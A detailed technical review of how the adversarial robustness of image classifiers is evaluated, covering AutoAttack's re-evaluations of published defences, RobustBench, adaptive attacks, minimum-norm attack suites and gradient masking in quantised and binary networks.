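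AutoAttack can also give a wrong result if the user connects it to the model incorrectly. Croce and Hein specify that the model must accept pixel values between 0 and 1 and return logits. If it returns probabilities instead, softmax saturation weakens the DLR attack and FAB, as it does cross-entropy, and they lose much of their advantage on confident models. In September 2021, Croce and Hein added automatic checks that warn the user when the standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient. The software still reports a robust accuracy after a warning, so readers of a paper that gives only this figure may not know that a warning appeared.

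## What AutoAttack found on published defences

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for nearly all the published defences that Croce and Hein tested. The models came from 35 papers, most of which appeared at leading machine learning and computer vision conferences. Some models were publicly available, some came directly from their authors, and Croce and Hein retrained the rest from published code. Several authors didn't reply or couldn't supply a model.

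Of these models, 49 were deterministic, meaning they always give the same answer for the same image. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than published for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 points for 8. The exception was a CIFAR-10 model by Qin and colleagues (2019), with a published robust accuracy of 52.81% and 52.84% under AutoAttack. Their evaluation used a version of PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts. At two passes per step, that is 72,000 passes per image, about seven times as many as AutoAttack needs. On average, however, the original evaluations used about as much computation as AutoAttack, so extra computation doesn't explain why AutoAttack usually gave lower figures.

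### Small drops and collapses

Most of the drops were small, with a median of 3.9 points across all 49 models and 2.9 points across the 36 that lost less than 10. Most of those 36 used some form of adversarial training. Some papers had tested only part of the test set, so chance may explain a drop of a point or two, but not one of 30 points. The table compares two ordinary cases with five collapses. All the models in it are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 except the last, which is for MNIST at 0.3.

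| Defence | Published robust accuracy | Auto-PGD on cross-entropy alone | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.53% |
| Feature Scatter | 60.6% | 64.42% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 71.40% | 36.45% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 57.23% | 56.64% | 34.22% |
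| Restricting the hidden space | 32.32% | 8.16% | 0.28% |
| Kernelised manifold mapping | 64.25% | 30.50% | 0.00% |

The 13 large drops seem to have two main causes. For six of the models, including the first three collapses in the table, the published figure was within 4 points of the result from Auto-PGD on cross-entropy alone. The published tests had roughly measured resistance to that one loss, and changing the loss exposed most of the error. On Feature Scatter, for example, the targeted DLR attack alone reduced robust accuracy to 37.29%. For another six, Auto-PGD on cross-entropy gave a result at least 12 points below the published figure, which suggests that the original search was weak. The last model, by Pang and colleagues (2020), fits neither pattern. Its published figure was 31.4%, while Auto-PGD on cross-entropy left 89.48% and the full ensemble left 0%, so the original attack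 was much stronger than AutoAttack's first component.

Several of the collapsed models used methods with "adversarial training" in their names. Two models trained with bilateral adversarial training lost 29 and 40 points. Training on altered images can still produce a model that mainly resists one kind of attack.

These errors also changed which defence looked best. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, adversarial interpolation training had the highest published robust accuracy, and one of the bilateral models had the second highest, at 66.9%. Under AutoAttack, the model trained with extra unlabelled images ranked first, while those two scored 36.45% and 26.93%, well below the 44.04% of the older network by Mądry and colleagues.

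For a few models, a mathematical proof limits how much AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained an MNIST model with a certified robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%. The true value lies between the two, so AutoAttack overestimates it by at most 0.64 points. For a CIFAR-10 model from the same paper, RobustBench lists a certified figure of 32.24% and an AutoAttack figure of 32.64%. Unlike most models, these were trained to make such proofs possible, so the close agreement is weak evidence about AutoAttack's accuracy on models with masked gradients.

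Croce and Hein also tested randomised defences, using versions of the attacks adapted to random choices. All nine results were below the published figures, seven of them by more than 10 points. ME-Net combined with adversarial training, for example, fell from 52.8% to 26.3% on 1,000 images. The nine results cover only six models from three papers, because three models were tested at two budgets. The drops for those three models are approximate, because the original paper gave only plots and Croce and Hein had to estimate the published figures.

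### How much each attack contributes

Each attack failed badly on at least one model, so none was safe to use alone. The table shows how often each attack, on its own, gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and on which model it fell furthest short of the best single attack.

| Attack | Models on which it beat the published figure | Largest shortfall | Model with the largest shortfall |
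|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 21 of 49 | 89 points | Pang and colleagues (2020) |
| Targeted Auto-PGD on DLR | 45 of 49 | Under 12 points | Xiao and colleagues (2020) |
| Targeted FAB | 39 of 49 | 59 points | Xiao and colleagues (2020) |
| Square Attack | 17 of 49 | 70 points | Chan and colleagues (2020) |

Targeted DLR is the best choice for an evaluator with time for only one attack. It came within 1 point of the full ensemble on 35 of the 40 models outside MNIST. But the five exceptions were all among the 13 models whose robustness fell furthest below the published figures, so the other attacks helped most where the published claims were least reliable. On MNIST, targeted DLR was more than 1 point behind the ensemble on six of nine models.

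Five years later, Melis and colleagues measured how much each attack adds when AutoAttack runs in its usual order. They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and four models. Three were ordinary robust models from RobustBench: the convolutional networks WideResNet-28-10 and PreActResNet-18, and the vision transformer XCiT-L12. They describe the fourth as a sparse ResNet-18 that relies on masked gradients. The table gives the cumulative success rate at 8/255, with the average number of passes per image in brackets.

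| Attacks run so far | WideResNet-28-10 | PreActResNet-18 | XCiT-L12 | Sparse ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 28.6% (196) | 38.8% (186) | 40.3% (195) | 64.3% (142) |
| Then targeted DLR | 32.2% (1,440) | 41.4% (1,260) | 41.8% (1,262) | 75.6% (629) |
| Then targeted FAB | 32.2% (3,290) | 41.4% (2,859) | 41.9% (2,848) | 75.6% (1,267) |
| Then Square Attack | 32.2% (6,683) | 41.4% (5,792) | 41.9% (5,755) | 86.5% (1,818) |

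The success rates for the three ordinary models are close to 100% minus their robust accuracy on RobustBench, so they appear to include images that the models misclassified before any attack.

On the three ordinary models, FAB and Square Attack together broke one more image out of 3,000, while the number of passes rose about 4.6 times. The results in the $\ell_2$ norm were similar, with no gain from these two attacks. Random starting points and averaged gradients changed the final success rate on these models by at most 0.2 points.

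On the sparse ResNet-18, by contrast, Square Attack raised the success rate by 10.9 points, which cut robust accuracy from 24.4% to 13.5%. FAB added nothing. For this model, Melis and colleagues cite the paper by Xiao and colleagues on k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer. "Sparse" therefore refers to the activations, and the result doesn't show how AutoAttack performs on networks with pruned weights.

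Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two Auto-PGD attacks on standard robust models and the full ensemble when the evaluator suspects masked gradients. That would save a lot of computation, but it requires the evaluator to know in advance which models are standard. Feature Scatter showed almost none of the usual signs of masking, and compression can introduce masking that the original model didn't have. Leaving out Square Attack also removes the ensemble's main check for masking.

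A compromise that takes less compute would be to run the full ensemble on a few hundred images first. If Square Attack adds 11 points, as it did on the sparse ResNet-18, it would fool the model on about 33 more images in a sample of 300. A small gain could still be missed, since even with 1,000 images, finding no further errors is compatible with a true gain of up to about 0.3 points.

Some researchers run only part of AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses both Auto-PGD attacks and Square Attack but omits FAB, and tests on a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images. Its robust accuracies are about 0.5 percentage points higher than those on RobustBench. A difference that small could come from a slightly easier sample of images, so it doesn't show that omitting FAB matters.

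### How RobustBench made AutoAttack the standard

AutoAttack became the usual test largely through RobustBench, a benchmark that grew out of Croce and Hein's leaderboard of AutoAttack results. RobustBench's maintainers run the attack on submitted models themselves instead of relying on self-reported figures. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of the field's reference benchmark.

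RobustBench excludes models with mostly zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop because a single fixed test does not suit them. Attackers can get around zero gradients with BPDA, but Croce and colleagues point out that such attacks are hard to standardise. If random components make a model's answer for an image change from run to run, the definition of robust accuracy changes too. Attacks on models with an optimisation loop usually need losses designed for the particular defence.

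Authors must also have a public paper and share the trained model with the maintainers. RobustBench can list a model temporarily without this if its authors have run AutoAttack themselves, but marks the result as unverified.

The leaderboard's rule against randomness is justified because it excludes randomised ensembles that could otherwise rank near the top without being robust. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) built simple ensembles of this kind from models with masked gradients, and estimated that they came close to the best known AutoAttack results on three datasets.

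For compressed models, the rule against zero gradients matters most, because a heavily quantised model may break it. A pruned model normally keeps useful gradients. RobustBench labels only two of its CIFAR-10 $\ell_\infty$ entries as compressed, with robust accuracies of 57.14% and 40.41%. Both are pruned networks, so the leaderboard offers almost no evidence about quantisation.

### The best known figure and the warning flag

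RobustBench invites researchers to submit attacks stronger than AutoAttack, and a separate column gives the lowest robust accuracy from any accepted evaluation. The maintainers introduced this partly to discourage defences that resist AutoAttack in particular.

In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leaderboard at 8/255 listed 98 defended models, and 16 of them had a best known figure below their AutoAttack figure. For 11 of the 16, the difference was at most 0.13 points. These came from adding MultiTargeted, another attack that aims at several wrong classes in turn. The other five differences were larger:

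| Model | AutoAttack | Best known | Flagged as potentially unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | Yes |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | Yes |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | No |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | No |
| MixedNUTS | 70.08% | 69.71% | No |

Stable Neural ODE shows that AutoAttack can overstate robustness. The defence builds on an existing model with a best known robust accuracy of 66.56%, and under AutoAttack it appeared to gain almost 5 points. When evaluators also tried adversarial examples made for the original model, the defence's robust accuracy fell to 64.20%, slightly below the original model's.

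The last column is based on AutoAttack's warning, which appears when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient attacks achieved. That takes more than 20 images on the full CIFAR-10 test set, but three are enough on a sample of 1,000, so chance can easily decide whether the warning appears on the smaller sample.

The warning caught the two largest errors in the table but missed the other three. It depends on Square Attack doing better than the gradient attacks, so it can't detect a model on which all four attacks do badly. It can also appear when nothing is unusual about the defence. On MNIST, Square Attack was the strongest single attack on eight of the nine models that Croce and Hein tested, including the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. A warning is therefore a reason to run more attacks, but a result without one may still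 be unreliable. For about a third of the CIFAR-10 entries, mostly older ones, the leaderboard lists the warning flag as "unknown".

Matching figures in the two columns don't prove much either, because they may only mean that nobody has submitted another attack. The evidence is better for models that many researchers have attacked. In 2021, Croce and colleagues noted that the two best attacks on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues differed by only 0.03 points. They also warned that some attacks may overfit to such familiar models, which is one reason RobustBench offers a large collection of other models for testing.

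### The leaderboard in 2026

The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench in April 2026 was a WideResNet-94-16 that Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) trained with an additional 300 million synthetic images. Its clean accuracy was 93.68% and its robust accuracy was 73.71%. The best model in the 2020 re-evaluation had scored 59.53%, about 14 points lower. A MeanSparse model had the highest AutoAttack accuracy, 75.28%, but it ranked second because RobustBench orders models by their best known robust accuracy.

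The leaderboard has changed little since 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, still lists the model by Bartoldson and colleagues first. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* counted 98 robust models on the leaderboard, all published between 2018 and 2024. The record may be out of date if newer defences have not been submitted.

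## Adaptive attacks and minimum-norm suites

AutoAttack is only a minimum test, because Croce and Hein fixed its settings in 2020 without knowing how later models would work. Designers of defences also know in advance which attacks it contains. A team that tries twenty designs and keeps the one with the highest robust accuracy under AutoAttack will tend to pick a design against which AutoAttack works poorly, even if nobody intends it.

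An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes more than a decade in which adaptive attacks broke one proposed defence after another. Adversarial training is the main exception, though it lowers clean accuracy and does little against types of perturbation that the training didn't include.

### How to design an adaptive attack

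Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked 13 defences from leading machine learning conferences and greatly reduced the accuracy of all of them. Almost all the original papers had already tried adaptive attacks. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken some earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one. The successful attacks needed no new techniques, and they were simpler than the ones in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues worked roughly as follows:

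1. Read the paper and its code, and guess which part of the defence makes existing attacks fail.
2. Write a loss that covers the whole defence, or only the part that matters, and that gradient steps can increase.
3. Choose a search method, run it, and use any failure to revise the guess.

The loss should also be consistent, meaning that a higher value always indicates a stronger attack. Suppose three classifiers decide between two classes by majority vote, and the attacker maximises the average probability of the wrong class. Wrong-class probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 average 0.5, but the vote is still correct. Probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.3 average only 0.44 and produce an error. The attack could therefore fail even with a perfect search, because the first set has the higher average.

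Mixup inference, one of the 13 defences, blends each image with randomly chosen other images and averages the network's logits over the blends. Its designers' adaptive attack generated several adversarial examples separately and averaged them. Averaging helps little if the attack used to generate each example doesn't work. Tramèr and colleagues instead put the blending inside the attack and computed the gradient through it at every step. Robust accuracy fell from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the same network achieves without the defence.

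Other defences could be broken with little more than a better search. Ensemble Diversity trains several networks to differ in their predictions for the wrong classes. Its designers reported a robust accuracy of 48.4% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01, using an attack with 10 steps, each a tenth of the budget. Tripling the step size lowered the figure to 26%, running 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and running the attack three times per image lowered it to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then used the Brendel-Bethge attack, which starts from a misclassified image far from the original and follows the decision boundary back towards it. With a few repeats, this attack broke every remaining image.

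### The case of "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that needs no adversarial training. It reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, comparable to those of the best models on RobustBench.

The network receives four copies of each image at once, at resolutions from 32×32 down to 4×4, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. Small classifiers then make predictions from several of its layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that when an attack turns a dog into a car at the output, the features in earlier layers still mostly resemble those of a dog. A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions:

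1. In each layer's logits, subtract the largest, so that the layer's favourite class scores 0.
2. For each class, subtract its highest score across the layers.
3. For each class, take the $k$-th highest score across the layers as the final score.

Suppose three layers give "cat" and "dog" the logits (5, 2), (4, 3) and (0, 20), and an attack has fooled only the last layer. The average logits are 3 for cat and 8.3 for dog, so the attack succeeds if the layers are averaged. CrossMax turns the logits into (0, −3), (0, −1) and (−20, 0). With $k=2$, it scores each class by its second-highest value, which is 0 for cat and −1 for dog, so the answer is still cat. But the layer that supplies each class's score can change as the image changes, so a gradient computed through one layer may soon stop being useful.

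Another point in the defence's favour was that when Fort and Lakshminarayanan ran an attack with no limit on the perturbation size, the resulting images looked like the target class, which suggested that the gradients were informative.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence using its official code and attacked it on 100 images from each dataset. The PGD rows in the table add one change at a time.

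| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Using examples made on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging gradients over random draws (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more draws and the Carlini-Wagner loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result per image from this attack and an adapted Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

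The largest single gain on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average, attacking that easier model, and testing the resulting images on the real defence. The final attack takes up to 80,000 passes per image, but computation alone doesn't explain the gap, because 500 steps of ordinary PGD did better than AutoAttack with about 1,000 passes.

With 100 images, the 95% margin of error on a robust accuracy of 11% is about 6 points, far too small to explain a 51-point drop. Zhang and colleagues couldn't directly attack the larger models that produced the 72% figure because Fort and Lakshminarayanan hadn't released them.

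Zhang and colleagues also measured the strength of the original attack with a test by Zimmerman and colleagues. The test measures the attack separately from the model's real robustness. The evaluator retrains the network's last layer so that every image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example within the budget, then runs the attack on the altered model. The original attack found an adversarial example for only 60% of images.

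The first version of the re-evaluation also contained a mistake. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage applied the perturbation budget to the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach ten times the permitted size. Fort found the error, and the table shows the corrected results. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy only if the attack stays within the budget. Zhang and colleagues now save the attacked images to disk and check them with a separate program.

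### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) tried to automate part of this diagnosis in *Indicators of Attack Failure*. They identified six ways a gradient attack can fail, each with a measurable symptom and a remedy.

| What goes wrong | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is missing or zero | The gradient has length zero, or computing it gives an error | BPDA |
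| The gradient is too noisy | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 points very close to the image | EOT |
| The attack discards a success | An earlier step fooled the model, but the last one doesn't | Return the best point found |
| The attack stops too early | The last 10 steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or another step size |
| The attack targets a simplified model | The result fools the simplified model but not the real one | Include the missing part in the attack |
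| The attack gets stuck | It fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

The evaluator checks the gradient on about ten images before running the full attack, and looks for the other symptoms of a failed attack afterwards. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) discarded successful adversarial examples.

They tested the indicators on seven defences whose original evaluations had failed. At least one indicator appeared for every defence, and the remedies reduced robust accuracy to 9% or less on 100 images. No indicator appeared for two networks that PGD had evaluated properly, one undefended and one adversarially trained. This is a fair test of whether the indicators recognise known mistakes, but it doesn't show how many unknown ones they would miss.

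In the same experiments, Auto-PGD worked better with cross-entropy than with the DLR loss on a model that adds a "reject" class for suspicious images, leaving 2% accuracy instead of 20%. That model tends to give all classes nearly equal scores on unusual images, which makes the denominator of the DLR loss tiny and saturates the loss. JPEG compression blocked Auto-PGD completely because the attack couldn't differentiate through it. Adversarial images made on the undefended network left the defence with at least 51% accuracy, while an attack with BPDA reduced it to 1%.

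Pintor and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD on six more models, most of them from RobustBench. On every model, the attack got stuck on some images, even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. They conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. That seems too strong, because an attack that gets stuck far from the original image may still search effectively within 8/255. They also tested only ten images per model, and for most models the attack got stuck on two to five of them. These failures are a reason to try another loss, but they don't show how much the robust accuracy would fall.

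### The Fast Minimum-Norm attack

Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, developed an attack that needs no budget. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) runs like PGD, except that the budget itself changes at every step:

1. **Adjust the budget.** If the current image fools the model, shrink the budget by a fraction $\gamma$. If it doesn't, but an earlier one did, enlarge the budget by the same fraction. Until the first success, estimate the distance to the boundary from the margin and its gradient, much as FAB does.
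2. **Adjust the image.** Take one gradient step that lowers the correct class's logit relative to the highest wrong one, then project the result onto the new budget.

Suppose that the attack has found an adversarial example at 10/255 and that $\gamma$ is 0.05. The budget shrinks to 9.5/255. If the projected image no longer fools the model, the budget grows to 9.975/255. The attack therefore swings back and forth across the boundary, and $\gamma$ falls during the run so that the swings become smaller:

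$$\gamma_k = \gamma_K + \tfrac{1}{2}(\gamma_0 - \gamma_K)\Big(1 + \cos\frac{k\pi}{K}\Big),$$

where $K$ is the number of steps. The attack returns the closest adversarial example that it met. Unlike Carlini-Wagner, it doesn't have to repeat the whole search for different values of a constant $c$.

Like other minimum-norm attacks, FMN gives the whole robustness curve in one run. AutoAttack needs a separate run for each budget. If it succeeds at 8/255, a change of 3/255 might also have been enough, and if it fails at 8/255, it might still succeed at 9/255.

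FMN still depends on its settings, and *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) tunes them for each model. It chooses among 12 usable combinations of three losses, three optimisers and two schedules for reducing the step size. For each combination, it runs 32 trials to look for the settings that give the smallest median distance. The first eight trials are spread across the possible settings. A statistical model then predicts which settings are worth trying next, balancing promising regions against unexplored ones.

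Mura and colleagues tested the tuned attacks on 1,000 images per dataset. At the standard budgets, HO-FMN did better than the stronger of two Auto-PGD versions on seven of nine CIFAR-10 models and on all three ImageNet models. The DLR loss usually gave the smallest distances. This comparison didn't include the full AutoAttack ensemble.

HO-FMN found its best distances in about 5 seconds, while Auto-PGD took about 20 seconds to search for the smallest successful budget by repeated halving. These times exclude HO-FMN's tuning, which took about 263 seconds per combination on a batch of 128 images, or roughly 53 minutes for all 12 combinations. Tuning makes sense for an important model, but it must be repeated for each new model, including each compressed version.

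### Measuring how good an attack is

AttackBench, the framework of Cinà and colleagues, compares each attack with the smallest distances that any attack in a pool found. The robustness curve that these distances give is the attack frontier. If $A_a$ is the area under one attack's curve and $A_*$ the area under the frontier, the optimality index is

$$\mathrm{AOI}(a) = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - A_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - A_*},$$

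where $\rho(0)$ is the clean accuracy and $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero.

If a model correctly classifies five images with frontier distances of 2, 5, 9, 12 and 20, the frontier reaches zero at 20, and the area under it is the average distance, 9.6. If an attack finds distances of 2, 6, 10, 16 and 24 for the same images, only the part of its curve up to 20 counts, so its area is 10.8. The index is $(20-10.8)/(20-9.6)$, or 88%.

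Scionis and colleagues used this index to build ensembles of attacks. Their pool contained seven minimum-norm methods, including FMN and a new version of Auto-PGD that adjusts its budget the way FMN does. Only three of the seven cover $\ell_\infty$. They added runs aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes and, for most methods, five random restarts. Each run could take up to 1,000 passes.

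Running the whole pool on every model would take too long, so a greedy procedure allocates a limited number of passes among the attacks. It starts with no attacks and repeatedly picks the increase in one attack's passes that improves the average index most per added pass. Suppose giving one attack its first 400 passes would raise the index by 2 points, while giving a second attack 100 more passes would raise it by 0.8. The procedure picks the second increase because it gains 0.008 points per pass, compared with 0.005 for the first. It stops when the passes run out or no increase improves the index.

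The researchers chose the ensembles on 17 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images per model. The ensembles use 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes, and each larger one extends the one before it. The table compares the largest ensemble with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out models.

| Norm | Models with an index at least as high as AutoAttack's | Models with a robust accuracy at least as low at the standard budget | Average robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
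|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| $\ell_2$ | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

The clearest improvement was in $\ell_2$, where AutoAttack reduced one ImageNet model's robust accuracy to 20.3% and the ensemble reduced it to 15.5%. In $\ell_\infty$, AutoAttack remained slightly stronger at its usual budgets. The two attacks tied on four of the five models in that row, and on the fifth the ensemble broke two more images out of 1,000. The ensemble took more computation than AutoAttack, which averaged at most 6,691 passes per image on these models, but it gave the whole curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size.

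The index results in $\ell_\infty$ need some caution because Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten budgets and joined the points with straight lines. Wherever the true curve dips below a line, this interpolation makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. The bias matters because the average indices on the held-out models were close, at 99.57% for the ensemble and about 99.2% for AutoAttack.

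### What the frontier leaves out

The attack frontier is only the best result among the attacks tried. If every attack misses the same adversarial examples, the frontier misses them too, and all the attacks may still score close to 100%. This is a real risk because every attack in Scionis and colleagues' pool uses gradients. They acknowledge that the ensembles don't give faithful results for models with masked gradients or non-differentiable steps.

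Comparisons between models have the same limit. Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new defence early if its curve after 4,000 passes already lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000, because further passes can only lower the new curve. However, the established curve is also an upper bound on robustness, so a stronger attack might lower it too and reverse the order.

### Rankings that change with the budget

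Rankings also depend on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack across a range of $\ell_2$ budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places. In $\ell_\infty$, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places. Only one pair of models in $\ell_\infty$ swapped order above the standard budget, so most of the changes in that norm probably occur at smaller budgets.

They propose ranking models by the area under the whole curve, divided by the area for an imaginary model with the largest distance on every image. This avoids choosing a budget but gives weight to large changes that may not interest the user. One CIFAR-10 model, trained against three norms at once, scored 60.4% on this measure in $\ell_2$, slightly above a second model's 59.5%. At the usual budget of 0.5, however, the first model's robust accuracy was 58.9%, compared with 70.3% for the second. The second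 model is therefore the better choice for somebody worried about small changes, despite its lower score.

### Better targets and pixel-sparse attacks

AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, but these may not be the easiest to reach when there are hundreds of classes. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) estimate the distance to each wrong class by dividing the gap between its logit and the correct class's logit by the size of that gap's gradient. They then target the classes with the smallest estimates. A class with a gap of 4 and a gradient of size 100 has an estimated distance of 0.04, so it is targeted before a class with a gap of 2 and a gradient of size 20, whose estimated distance is 0.1. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, their attack succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did and some others, in about a fifth of the time.

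A different threat model lets the attacker change at most $k$ pixels, each to any value. Its standard test, sparse-AutoAttack, combines two versions of sparse PGD with Sparse-RS, a random search that uses no gradients. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) shows why the suite needs both approaches. On two models trained against sparse PGD, sparse PGD left 75–84% of images unbroken, while Sparse-RS left 35–61%. On an ImageNet transformer with $k=50$, sparse PGD was stronger, leaving 30.5% unbroken compared with 40.3% for Sparse-RS.

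The paper's own attack uses the gradient to propose which pixels to change, but keeps a change only if it improves the true loss. In 17 of 18 tests, it was stronger than the whole suite or within a point of it, using less than half the suite's maximum computation.

These results also show how much a frontier depends on the attacks in its pool. Scionis and colleagues built their sparse ensembles mainly around a method called σ-zero, and the largest ensemble scored at least 98% on every held-out model. But in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, σ-zero and a related attack left 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images unbroken as sparse-AutoAttack on the CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. The two papers' figures aren't directly comparable, because sparse-AutoAttack counts whole pixels and the ensembles don't have to change whole pixels. Still, an ensemble can have a high index even if stronger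 attacks exist outside the pool.

### When to use a fixed test

The main advantage of a fixed test is that its results are comparable. An adaptive attack depends on its designer's skill and patience, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that no program can replace the designer's work. If different people attack two models adaptively, one model may score lower only because its attackers tried harder.

A fixed test compares two models fairly only if its error is about the same for both. AutoAttack overstated the robustness of "Ensemble everything everywhere" by about 51 percentage points on CIFAR-10, while its error on many ordinary adversarially trained models appears to be less than one point. Under AutoAttack alone, the defence would have a robust accuracy of 61.8%, higher than the 59.53% of the best CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's 2020 re-evaluation.

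Compression can create the same imbalance, because rounding may remove useful gradients from the compressed model but not from the original. An evaluator can first run the fixed suite on both models. If the compressed model needs an adapted attack, the evaluator should try an equally strong one on the original, so that unequal effort isn't mistaken for a difference in robustness. A robustness curve then shows whether the result holds at other perturbation budgets, but if all the attacks rely on the same misleading gradients, the curve will overstate robustness at every budget.

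## Quantised networks

Quantisation can make an attack fail for two reasons, which need different remedies. Rounding can remove the gradient that the attack follows, and low-bit weights can inflate the logits until cross-entropy saturates. Most of the evidence comes from binary networks, which store each weight, and sometimes each activation, as either −1 or 1.

### What rounding does to gradients

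Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, use a common rule for rounding an activation $a$ between 0 and 1 to $n$ bits:

$$Q(a) = \frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^n-1)\,a\big)}{2^n-1}.$$

With 2 bits, the possible outputs are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Activations of 0.40 and 0.45 both become 1/3, while 0.55 becomes 2/3. A plot of $Q$ is a staircase, and *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the slope is zero on each step and undefined at each jump. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is a product of slopes along the path from image to loss, so rounding a whole layer of activations makes the gradient zero, and PGD stays at its starting point.

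Training runs into the same problem, because gradient descent needs slopes too. The usual answer is the straight-through estimate, which rounds on the forward pass and gives the rounding a slope of 1 on the backward pass. Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, write it as

$$y = a + \mathrm{sg}\big[Q(a) - a\big],$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ (stop gradient) marks a quantity that the software treats as a constant when it differentiates. On the forward pass the two copies of $a$ cancel and leave $Q(a)$. On the backward pass only the first $a$ counts, so the slope is 1. This is BPDA with its simplest replacement, and an evaluator who attacks a model in the framework that trained it often gets the estimate without asking for it.

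A slope of 1 matches the staircase's average slope but is wrong at almost every point on it. Moving an activation from 0.40 to 0.45 doesn't change the output, although a slope of 1 implies a change of 0.05. Moving it from 0.45 to 0.55 changes the output by 0.33, more than three times the implied 0.10. These errors grow as the number of bits falls.

Evaluators usually attack a simulation that keeps the rounded values in floating-point format, because the integer program on the chip provides no gradients. For 8-bit models, the simulation seems to match the chip closely. One of Rehman and Shafique's brain-signal classifiers had an accuracy under PGD of 27.58% in simulation and 27.78% on an Nvidia Jetson board.

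### Weights and activations

Rounding only the weights leaves the network differentiable in its input, because the attacker changes the image and the weights are constants after training. If quantisation changes a weight from 0.30 to 1/3, the slope with respect to the activation it multiplies also changes from 0.30 to 1/3. This slope is exact, so the attack does not need a straight-through estimate.

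Activations depend on the image, so rounding them puts a step function, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, between the image and the loss. If a network in which only the weights are quantised masks its gradients, something other than activation rounding must be the cause.

### The claim that binary networks resist attack

In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) proposed that very low precision improves robustness as well as memory use and speed. They trained small MNIST networks whose hidden layers had binary weights and activations. Under FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the largest binary network had 78% accuracy, compared with 17% for its full-precision counterpart.

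Galloway and colleagues also trained binary networks with a small learned multiplier in the hidden layers, to compensate for the unusually large activations that weights of ±1 produce. The largest of these kept only 16%, although it was just as binary as the first network, so binary values alone can't explain the 78%. They compared the networks without the multiplier to defensive distillation and warned that these networks mask gradients, so their paper is more careful than the claim others took from it.

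They also drew the binary weights at random on every forward pass, which sharply reduced the effect of iterative attacks. Lin et al. and Bernhard et al. object that this makes the gradients stochastic.

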